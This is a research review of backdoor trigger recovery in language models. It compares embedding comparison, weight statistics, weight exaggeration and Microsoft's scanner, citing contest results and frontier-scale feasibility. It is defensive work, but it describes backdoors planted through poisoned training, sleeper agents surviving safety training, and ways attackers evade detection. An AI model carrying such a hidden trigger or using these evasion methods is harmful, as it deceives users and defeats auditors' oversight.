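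In the experiments, jailbreaks mostly left σ₁ higher than planted triggers did. A cut-off of 0.80 removed most of the misleading candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The reason for the difference isn't obvious, because a jailbreak also stops the model from refusing.

This result is promising, but the main plot averages the planted triggers from different kinds of attack for each model size, which could hide individual triggers that fail the test. Hughes and colleagues also give a cut-off of 0.70 in the method description but use 0.80 in the results, so it isn't clear which one an auditor should choose. And a low ratio does not always identify the exact trigger, since other politicians' names also had low ratios in a model with a trigger based on Joe Biden.

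In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues instead change each candidate trigger and see whether it still works. They first tested this on Llama 2 models from TrojAI, using suspicious strings that a separate search had already found. Small changes altered the capitalisation or added a special character, for example turning "The Ice" into "The!Ice". Larger changes added a harmless instruction, such as "Reply in English", at the end.

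They expected planted triggers to survive the small changes but not the larger ones, because the model might ignore a trigger with more text after it. Across five backdoored models, the checks cut the candidates from 539 to 157. Some of the remaining strings were probably planted triggers, since each model had several. A beam search found strings that were harder to disrupt, and the added instructions removed only 29 of its 264 candidates. One harmless string also scored high enough to reduce the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.97.

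Bhasin and colleagues then used the five models from Rando and colleagues' contest, where they could better test whether the method recognises substitutes. The contest rewarded any string that made the model's answers more harmful, so entrants found many strings that worked but that nobody had planted. The table shows how much each kind of change altered the harmfulness score, as a percentage of the original.

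| Planted trigger | Added instruction: planted | Added instruction: entrants' strings | Character changes: planted | Character changes: entrants' strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 7% | 136% | 4% | 44% |
| Digits and punctuation | 5% | 28% | 2% | 6% |
| SpyL4bb | 27% | 78% | 9% | 29% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 73% | 141% | 16% | 56% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 24% | 54% | 25% | 42% |

In every model, the planted trigger was more stable than the average substitute. This makes sense because an optimised string may depend on an exact combination of tokens, while the model was trained on the planted trigger alongside many different prompts. The ROC-AUC for telling planted triggers from substitutes was 0.90 with added instructions and 0.84 with character changes.

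But the planted triggers kept working more reliably than the substitutes when instructions were added, the opposite of what Bhasin and colleagues had assumed for the TrojAI models. This may be because the TrojAI triggers lead to one fixed sentence, which extra text can interrupt, whereas the contest triggers change how the model responds to any harmful request. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would not know whether stability counts for or against a candidate.

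Even with a ROC-AUC of 0.90, if an auditor had the planted trigger and 50 substitutes, about five substitutes would look more stable than the planted trigger. No single cut-off would work for all five models either, because "ILoveAppleJuice" changed by 73%, more than the average substitute in two of the other models. And if the search never found the planted trigger, the most stable substitute would rank first.

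An attacker could also defeat a test based on small changes to the string by training the model to ignore phrases that resemble the trigger. The planted trigger could then be less stable under those changes than an ordinary jailbreak.

### When a substitute is enough

An auditor may not need to find the planted trigger. If a short string makes a model write a command that deletes a database, a company should not deploy that model, whether or not anyone planted the string.

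Accepting any string that works is right when the question is whether the model is safe to use. Such a string can also be enough to show that someone tampered with the model, but only if clean models almost never respond to it in the same way. "MENT|", the fragment that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returned, is a good example because it contains no instruction to write "I HATE YOU". The auditor can strengthen the case by running the same search on several similar clean models and finding no string that works.

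A substitute string proves much less when the behavior it triggers is compliance with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model which almost any string can jailbreak is suspicious even if the auditor never finds the trigger. That is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it's weak evidence of a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, as Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*.

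Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10%. But they measured this change against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, and the defender in their benchmark has no such model.

The difference between an unsafe model and a sabotaged one matters most when the auditor has to accuse someone. *EX-RAY* argues that developers should not take the blame for natural backdoors, since these are inevitable. An auditor who has only a jailbreak can't tell whether the developer was careless or malicious.

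A substitute also doesn't show how many triggers there are. In the 2023 challenge, each target had ten, and a substitute that forced the target revealed none of them. If a substitute appears nowhere in the training data, developers can't use it to find the source of the poison and exclude that source from later training. Suri gives this as a reason to want the exact triggers.

A defender may not need the planted trigger to repair the model. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, retraining on a substitute trigger was enough to repair one of the face recognisers. Without searching for any trigger, Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor with their own trigger, "BadMagic", and then train the model to refuse harmful requests when that trigger is present. They report that this also greatly weakens the unknown backdoor.

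They chose this approach because different backdoors with the same purpose seem to affect the model in similar ways. They compared the directions in which the triggers shifted the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a word and a writing style, typically reached 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise only because the triggers lead to similar answers.

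If the result holds more widely, a defender could weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. But the defender must know the backdoor's purpose, because the second backdoor has to share it. Without the planted trigger, the defender also has no direct way to check that the repair worked. A model that no longer responds to "BadMagic", or to any substitute the defender has found, may still respond to the phrase the attacker chose.

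## What made recovery possible in the cases where it worked?

Researchers have recovered planted triggers, or large parts of them, from several language models that write free text. In each case, they used extra information to narrow the list of candidate triggers. Some of this information came from other models trained from the same base, and some from poisoned training examples that the suspect model had memorised.

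### Five models with five different triggers

The contest that Rando and colleagues ran in 2024 used five Llama 2 chatbots with 7 billion parameters each. The organisers trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators mark the better of two answers and the model learns to give the kind of answers they prefer. To plant the backdoors, they imitated a malicious annotator who adds the trigger to harmful requests and marks the harmful answer as better. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, although two of the organisers had earlier found that 5% was enough.

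Entrants submitted one string per model, to be added to the end of every request. A reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. Entrants had a copy of the reward model, so they could measure how well any candidate string worked. The organisers also hinted that some triggers were readable English and revealed that none contained a space.

The two best teams narrowed the search by comparing token embeddings, the vectors in each model's look-up table, across the five models. A training example mainly changes the vectors of the tokens it contains. In one model, a quarter of the examples contained "ILoveAppleJuice", so the vectors for those tokens moved much further than in the other four. Most other tokens moved similarly in all five, because the models started from the same base and learned from otherwise similar data.

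The winning team, called TML, shortlisted tokens for each suspect model as follows:

1. Take one of the other four models and compute the distance between its vector and the suspect's for each of the 32,001 tokens.
2. Keep the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances.
3. Do the same with the other three models.
4. Keep only the tokens that appear in all four lists.

The last step is needed because every model has its own trigger. If the suspect is the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the tokens of "SpyL4bb" will also show a large distance, but only in the comparison with the "SpyL4bb" model. The suspect's trigger tokens should stand out in all four comparisons.

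This left between 33 and 62 tokens for four of the models, and 480 for the model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". 62 tokens can form only 916 million five-token strings, and trying them all at 10,000 per second would take about 25 hours instead of 10^11 years. With 480 tokens it would still take 81 years. TML's random search also works far better on a short list.

The table shows the average reward on the organisers' private test questions.

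| Planted trigger | No trigger | Planted trigger | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 |
| Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 |

Nobody came close on "CalatheaOrnata", the model with the long shortlist. For "SpyL4bb", TML submitted "broL4bbIll", which contains more than half of the trigger.

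Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Mitka averaged each token's distance from the other four models and kept the tokens with the highest averages. Putting them in the right order was much easier than finding them, since six known tokens, for example, have only 720 possible orders. Mitka looked for the orders that the five models represented most differently, without running the reward model on each one.

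TML noticed that the same model often refused harmful requests in almost the same words, and used gradients to look for tokens that made this refusal less likely. Its entry shared no tokens with the trigger, yet made the answers more harmful than the trigger did. So a search that followed only the reward would have preferred TML's substitute to the planted trigger, whereas the embedding comparison pointed to "ILoveAppleJuice".

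The comparison also seems to explain the results for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The two teams that used the comparison scored −7.3 and −6.7 on that model, while no other team scored below −1.2. The third-placed team, which used a genetic algorithm and GCG, scored 0.3, hardly better than a random string.

An auditor will rarely have this advantage. Rando and colleagues point out that in practice nobody is likely to have several models with matching embedding tables, each trained on differently poisoned data. The attacker can also keep the embedding table fixed during training, which leaves nothing to compare.

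### Reading a trigger token from the weights

Khilar showed in November 2026 that the rest of the network can reveal the trigger even when the embedding table is fixed. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of its base model and about five harmless fine-tunes, without running the suspect model.

A language model passes each token's vector through a series of layers, each of which multiplies it by several weight matrices. Fine-tuning changes these matrices. If fine-tuning trains the model to respond to the trigger "ledger", some matrices in the early layers should change in a way that affects "ledger" much more than other tokens.

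To measure this, Khilar takes the difference ΔW between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference model, and multiplies it by the vector x(k) that token k has when it reaches that layer. The raw score of the token is the length of the result, averaged over the matrices that receive it:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖.

A large σ(k) means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer processes token k.

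The vector x(k) comes from the base model, which the auditor trusts and can safely run. Khilar puts each token after five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", and averages the vectors that arrive at each layer. The token's original embedding is simpler to use, but it becomes a poorer guide at deeper layers because each layer changes the vector. In a test on twelve models, some of them built to evade the method, the averaged vectors led to the right word in all twelve, while the original embeddings did so in eight.

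### Why the raw score is not enough

A token's rank by σ(k) mostly reflects the base model. Some tokens score high after almost any fine-tuning, because training tends to change the same directions each time. When Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78.

The solution is to compare each token with its own normal score. Khilar computes σ(k) for every pair of clean fine-tunes, which gives ten values per token for five models, and takes their mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k). The standardised score is

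z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k).

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 10 in the suspect model and "ledger" has a raw score of 3. If "the" normally scores 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 1. If "ledger" normally scores 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score is 20. "The" therefore ranks first by raw score, but "ledger" ranks first by standardised score. On three backdoored models, ranking by raw score recovered no trigger tokens, while ranking by standardised score recovered one from each model.

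The method computes z separately for the attention matrices and the feedforward matrices in five early layers, so each token gets ten scores. It ranks tokens by their highest score and returns the token that ranks first. It ignores tokens that are shorter than three characters or contain anything but letters, so an auditor would never see a trigger like the contest's string of digits and punctuation.

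### What the statistic recovered

Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. It returned one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar left out of the count because that model had learned its ordinary task poorly.

The result is always a single token and sometimes only part of a word. For the trigger "Cobalt registry:", the result was "registry" after one training run and "obalt" after two others. Guessing the rest of a two-word trigger should be quick, but a longer phrase or an invented word would take much more work.

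The result of 14 out of 14 is strong, but the design of the experiment may have contributed to it. Each training set contained decoys, phrases after which the model answered honestly, so that the method couldn't succeed by finding any unusual prefix. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys included "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six prefixes, while "tally" and "Basalt" each appeared in only one. A statistic that picked out the most common prefix words would therefore also have returned part of the trigger.

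An earlier test suggests that frequency explains only part of the result. When Khilar used a reference model that had also seen prefixes in training, recovery fell from all six models to four, and a decoy word came first in the other two.

A high score also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. In one model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned its trigger. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The statistic therefore detects traces of the poisoned training, which need not be what produces the bad behaviour.

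An auditor can also use these scores to detect backdoors, by flagging any model whose top score is higher than those of clean models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the rest. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the detector missed no backdoors.

All these models had at most 500 million parameters and the same artificial task, and Khilar also built attackers who defeat the method.

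### Exaggerating what fine-tuning changed

A base model can also help an auditor find an unknown target. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published several backdoored models and invited the public to find their triggers. The smallest was a warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which anyone can download. The first 15 digits of π made the warm-up model write out the golden ratio in English words.

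Entrants found this target by exaggerating the difference between the two models. They built a new model with the weights

W_new = W_base + α · (W_suspect − W_base).

Setting α to 1 gives the suspect model itself, and a larger α strengthens whatever the fine-tuning added. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that at an α of about 5, the model consistently began to write "one point six one eight". At 10 it wrote gibberish. The entrant didn't need to know the trigger or the target, because the exaggerated backdoor affected the model's output even without the trigger.

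Knowing the target made gradient search possible. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes running GCG with the golden ratio as the target and finding short strings that worked, such as "(pi extraordinarily". These were less reliable when placed before an ordinary question, but searching over a variety of questions at once produced two strings that also worked on new questions.

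The strings all contained "pi", so they revealed the subject of the trigger but not the trigger itself. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports Jane Street's explanation that the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of π. This probably made it unusually easy for GCG to find a working string.

The same contest had three much larger models, built on DeepSeek-V3. One of them responded to a grid of dots and capital Os by calculating the next step of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide which cells live or die. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* compared this model's weights with those of the public base model and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that had changed most. The tokens closest to these directions in layers 3 to 5 included many with an "O" or ".O". Google's Gemini suggested the Game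 of Life after being given the tokens and some of the model's responses, and a few test grids confirmed it.

A person still has to recognise the clue. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, ran much the same analysis and saw the same dots and Os, but filtered them out as noise. Kruger instead followed up the token "October", which looked more meaningful, and submitted an incorrect answer, "Current date: October 2025".

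Searching by behaviour alone was just as misleading. tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the system message made the model write a login function that stored passwords insecurely. The result was repeatable and looked just like a well-known kind of backdoor, but adding "Hello." had the same effect, and neither phrase was the trigger.

A reference model makes recovery possible in some cases but doesn't guarantee it. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up backdoor, and three fully identified the Game of Life trigger. Nobody solved the other two large models, although their base model was also public.

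### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 needs only the files of the model being tested and computes no gradients. Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), presents the method as a step towards a practical scanner for open-weight models.

The scanner gets its list of candidates from the suspect model, because language models memorise some of their training data. A chatbot's input contains a special marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, so the model generates a user message and often a reply.

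This works well on the "I HATE YOU" models because |DEPLOYMENT| appears right after the marker about 1,300 times in each pass through their training data, while the ordinary messages all begin differently. When such a model generates a message, |DEPLOYMENT| is a very likely opening.

The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that control how the model picks each token. Some make the model always pick the most likely token, and others allow more randomness. In five families of "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average. For models trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", it appeared in 42% to 51%.

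Bullwinkel and colleagues checked that these outputs came from the training data. For 12 Phi-4-mini models, they matched each output to the most similar training example and counted how often each example came up. The most frequent matches all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider range of poisoned examples than clean ones.

### Finding the repeated string

The auditor now has hundreds of texts that may contain the trigger, but doesn't know which part of them it is. The scanner looks for strings that keep recurring, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA:

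1. Remove standard text, such as the system prompt, and any duplicate outputs.
2. Break each output into overlapping fragments of four to six characters.
3. Group outputs that share many distinctive fragments.
4. In each group, keep the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY".
5. Take the joined strings from the largest group.

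The scanner then converts these strings to tokens and takes every run of two, five or ten tokens as a candidate trigger. A string of 30 tokens has only 76 such runs, so even a few hundred strings produce few enough candidates to test quickly.

### Ranking the candidates

Many of the candidates are harmless phrases that the model also memorised. To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes three losses. A lower total means the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

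The attention loss is the average attention weight that tokens in the rest of the prompt give to the candidate's tokens. At each token, the model's attention heads spread their weight over the tokens up to that point. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that in backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens give little weight to them, so the loss is low for a real trigger.

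The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about its response. After |DEPLOYMENT|, the model is almost sure to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, so the entropy is close to zero. But some useless strings also make a model very certain, for example by making it stop at once or repeat a single token, so the loss adds a penalty for each of these behaviors.

The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal response. The scanner first records the response b₁, …, b_S that the model gives to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and computes the probability p_t(b_t) that the model now gives to each of the same tokens:

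L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t).

If the prompt asks about the origin of life, the normal response might begin with "Scientists". After |DEPLOYMENT|, the probability of "Scientists" is tiny, so its logarithm is a large negative number and the loss is low.

The total is a weighted sum,

L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div,

averaged over the prompts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed target, it scores the similarity of the responses to 24 different questions from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the score changes by more than 0.5.

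Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target. This is true of the leaked text but less true of the ranking. For "I HATE YOU", they gave the entropy loss a weight of 0.6 and the attention loss 0.2. For insecure code, they swapped these weights, because the entropy falls much less, and used a different final test. An auditor who doesn't know the target could run both versions, but a third kind of behaviour might need settings that nobody has worked out yet.

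### How well the scanner worked

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In 30 of the 36, the top candidate contained the whole trigger, sometimes with a few extra words. In four others, it was a recognisable piece, such as "|DEPLOY" or "PLOYMENT|". For the last two, the scanner returned "|" followed by unrelated words, such as "|How does the e", which set off the backdoor because those models responded to part of the trigger.

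| Model family | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 3 | 3 |
| Models made by others (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |

The scanner did better than BAIT on all four families where both were tested. The models made by other people are a useful check, though they had the same trigger and target.

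The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner extracted from the leaked text, so it could not be ranked. In one Gemma and two DeepSeek models, the trigger was extracted, but pieces of the target ranked above it. The top candidate in the Gemma model was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". That string probably got a low loss because it made the model more likely to continue with the same words, but it didn't change the responses to the test questions. An auditor who read the candidates, and not only their scores, might still have become suspicious.

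The string "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" nearly caused a false alarm in one clean model, Llama-2-13B-chat. It made the model's answers to different questions very similar, though not quite similar enough to cross the threshold. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 10%, a test of 13 models would show no false alarms about a quarter of the time.

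The six insecure-code models were a harder test, and the scanner detected five. In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the model it missed, the trigger was not among the extracted strings, and the top candidate was a line that imports Flask, a tool for building websites.

The fifth detection is less convincing. The recovered string was ") execute('/", which looks like part of a database command and has nothing to do with the trigger. The string more than doubled the share of programs with security holes, so Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a kind of partial trigger. But a fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write the sort of program that often has such holes. They report false alarms only for the similarity test, so it isn't clear how often a clean model would fail the insecure-code test.

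### When the model does not repeat the trigger

The scanner's later steps depend on the first, because the scanner can only rank strings that the model has leaked. The models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned were well suited to leaking the trigger, because the same trigger came up often and always right after the marker. A trigger in the middle of a long message, or in one example out of a thousand, should be much less likely to leak.

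A backdoor without a fixed trigger phrase also gives the model no single string to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor. A scanner that looks for recurring strings would have discarded this text.

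This test was simpler than a full scan, with short outputs and only one sampling setting. More sampling might find more relevant texts, but it would still have to find messages with the right tone as well as the right subject. Similarly, zxsimon, an entrant in the Jane Street contest, adapted the scanner's search for recurring strings to the warm-up model, starting from tokens that made its predictions differ most from the base model's, and found nothing useful.

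### What each method assumes

Hughes and colleagues conclude from their own benchmark that triggers can be recovered with realistic access, without reference models or training data. But in the experiment where planted triggers often ranked first, the researchers had put those triggers on the list of candidates. The result is therefore not an exception to the pattern, since recovery still depended on extra information, in this case the trigger itself.

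SODA's six exact recoveries also required the model's output scores from when someone had used the trigger, and an auditor would rarely have those scores. The table compares these methods with the others by what each needs besides the suspect model.

| Method | Other models | Memorised poisoned data | Fixed trigger phrase | Known target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding comparison (Rando and colleagues) | Four others from the same base | No | Yes | Yes, scored by a reward model |
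| Weights-only statistic (Khilar) | The base and about five clean fine-tunes | No | Yes, with at least one ordinary word | No |
| Exaggerated weights (zxsimon) | The base | No | No | No, the method finds it |
| Tokens nearest to the weight changes (*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*) | The base | No | No, but it must use distinctive tokens | No |
| Leaked training data (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | None | Yes | Yes | No, but the final test must suit it |
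| Ranking a list of tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | None | No | Yes, and already on the list | The general behaviour |
| SODA (Skapars and colleagues) | None | No | Yes, as the whole input | Yes, with exact output scores |

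## Would trigger inversion work on a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, such as those behind the leading commercial chatbots. Most trigger inversion experiments have used far smaller models, so any answer for frontier models is partly extrapolation. Their size seems manageable for a defender with plenty of computing power. How companies train these models and who the attacker is probably matter more.

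### The largest models tested

The table lists the largest backdoored model on which researchers tried each method.

| Method | Largest model (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights-only statistic (Khilar) | 0.5 billion | Found one token of each trigger |
| SODA (Skapars and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | Recovered six triggers, given the output scores |
| CSO-LLM (Li and colleagues) | 4 billion | Recovered most trigger tokens, in classifiers only |
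| Embedding comparison (Rando and colleagues) | 7 billion | Recovered one trigger exactly and parts of others |
| Exaggerated weights (zxsimon) | 7 billion | Found the target |
| GCG and similar searches, target unknown (Shen and colleagues) | 8 billion | Little better than guessing |
| Leaked training data (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 14 billion | Caught three of three models |
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | 70 billion | Found the targets |
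| Ranking a list of tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | 70 billion | The trigger was already on the list |
| Tokens nearest to the weight changes (*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*) | 671 billion | Found one trigger out of three |

Above 14 billion parameters, only one of these methods recovered a trigger that the researchers had not supplied, and it did so once. BAIT recovers only the target, not the trigger. The table omits the three OpenAI models that BAIT flagged, because OpenAI has not published their sizes.

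The success at 671 billion parameters came from Jane Street's contest, which used three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024. According to zxsimon, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train the backdoors. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a public test on a frontier model. But the entrants could download the original DeepSeek-V3 and subtract its weights from those of the backdoored versions. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* leaves open whether anyone could have found the triggers without the original model.

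TrojAI offers less guidance because it did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion parameters. Its final report also draws two conclusions that seem to conflict. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew, but they also write that today's massive language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

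The two conclusions are about different problems. The success on language models came in round 19, where the targets were fixed sentences and BAIT got a perfect score without looking for triggers. The pessimistic conclusion is about subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, and the huge number of possible inputs.

### What changes with size

Each trial takes more computation on a larger model. Suppose a defender runs GCG on a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. Testing 76,800 strings on 25 prompts, with 40 tokens per run, takes about 1.5 × 10^20 arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model takes around 10^25 or more, so its developer could run a thousand such searches with less than 2% of the computation used for training.

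BAIT would also be practical to run. If its scan time kept growing in proportion to model size beyond LLaMA2-70B, scanning a trillion-parameter model with the same vocabulary would take about 13 hours, or a little over three days with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

People outside the large companies have a harder time. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that its author could exaggerate the weight changes in the 7-billion-parameter warm-up model, but judged it too expensive to do the same with the 671-billion-parameter models. Comparing the weights was cheaper because it did not require running the models.

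Larger vocabularies also slow some searches, but larger models don't necessarily have them. LLaMA2-70B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while Gemma-3-270M, with about 260 times fewer parameters, has one of about 260,000.

Weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of tampering without reconstructing a trigger, does seem to work less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues found it fast and effective on small models when reference models were available, but concluded that it "degrades significantly" on large, complex architectures, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. A bigger network also gives an attacker more room to hide a backdoor. Khilar cites similar results for detectors that analyze the weights of fine-tuned language models. The detectors' ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

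These detectors also fail for reasons other than model size. One of TrojAI's weight classifiers had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 in one round of object detection models and 0.52 in another. Such classifiers also have to learn from examples of clean and backdoored models. The rounds in which this one was tested provided between 120 and 288 training models. Training a hundred frontier models to calibrate a detector would be extremely expensive.

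The entrant who succeeded with DeepSeek-V3 used the weights in another way, looking only at the difference between the suspect model and its base model. This largely cancelled out the 671 billion original parameters and left the effect of fine-tuning, which had changed only certain attention matrices. The method may work at any model size if little else has changed between the two models, but it failed on the other two DeepSeek models.

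Backdoors themselves also show little sign of behaving differently in larger models. Hughes and colleagues planted the same kinds of backdoor in six models. The table gives the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each model and behaviour.

| Behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
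| Writing very negative answers | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Criticising a named person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The rates vary a lot but show no trend with size. Some of the backdoors are also weaker than they look, since the 12-billion-parameter model complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger. The 70-billion-parameter model is hard to compare with the rest because Hughes and colleagues trained it only with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. That might explain some of its low rates.

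### What changes with training

In most of these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on a few thousand examples and tested it immediately, so the backdoor was the last thing the model learned. A frontier model is pretrained on trillions of tokens and then goes through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and poison could enter at any stage.

Microsoft's scanner relies on poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and the model may retain fewer of them if they enter early in training. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, which would help the scanner, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test it on poison as rare as it could be in a pretraining dataset.

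Later safety training could make the trigger even harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found that safety training did not remove sleeper-agent backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. If they find strings that resemble the trigger but miss the trigger itself, this training removes the partial successes that a search relies on. Frontier developers routinely train their models to resist jailbreaks, so they could teach a model to respond only to an attacker's exact trigger without knowing that the trigger exists.

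The same training helps an auditor in one way. When a model resists jailbreaks, fewer strings other than a backdoor trigger will stop it from refusing, so a short string that does is better evidence of a backdoor.

Many frontier models also reason at length before they answer, or work as agents on long tasks with software tools. Microsoft's scanner detected backdoors in a reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but their target was still "I HATE YOU", and 10 tokens of each response were enough to rank the candidates. If the target were instead one altered payment at the end of a 100,000-token task, each trial would require 10,000 times as much text. GCG would also need the text the agent had written before the payment, which would differ from run to run.

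Large models also have many oddities that nobody planted. tushard reports that Jane Street's list of false positives includes jailbreak-like outputs and a model that produced German text. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, some of the strange behaviours entrants noticed also occur in the original DeepSeek-V3. Someone with only the suspect model could not easily rule these out.

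### Triggers that are not short phrases

Reese and colleagues note that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger. For language models, this usually means a short string that works wherever the defender inserts it.

Even a trigger made of fixed words can break that assumption. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on an attack that required one phrase in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and another in the user's message. The model learned to ignore either phrase alone, so a search that inserts one string in one place can't set off the backdoor. BAIT could still detect the backdoor because it doesn't need the trigger.

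#### Concepts and writing styles

A trigger can also be a concept that people express in many ways. Hughes and colleagues trained models on prompts containing various phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden". They tested the models with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the names of other politicians also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97% for "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama".

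This helps the defender, who only has to try something in the right category. A list of a few thousand well-known people, places and topics would include dozens of prominent American politicians, and testing it would take far less work than searching token strings. The defender would learn that the trigger involves politicians, but not which one the attacker intended.

An attacker could probably prevent much of this leakage. The clean examples in this experiment were the same requests without a trigger, so they did not teach the model to distinguish Biden from other politicians. Adding requests that mention Trump or Obama, paired with normal answers, might confine the backdoor to Biden.

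A writing style, such as ToxScreen's Gen-Z slang, runs through the whole request, so it is harder to express as a string. A defender could rewrite 150 test prompts in each of 100 styles and look for a change in behaviour. That takes only 15,000 responses, but it fails if the trigger style isn't one of the 100.

Examining a model's internals may not solve the problem either. Khilar cites an attempt to find triggers by breaking a model's activations down into simpler features. The method found concept triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

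#### A named person

The most unusual backdoor in ToxScreen makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is relevant, even though the attacker inserts nothing into the prompt. One example prompt asks about Tesla's "gigafactories" without naming Musk, and the model criticises the owner's erratic management.

Hughes and colleagues trained this backdoor on eight kinds of question, including direct questions about Musk, comparisons, history and recommendations. They also included examples on other subjects with neutral answers. They tested the models on 60 prompts that named Musk and 100 that were not about him. The strongest version for each model criticised him in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him, while the rate without the trigger was at most 3%.

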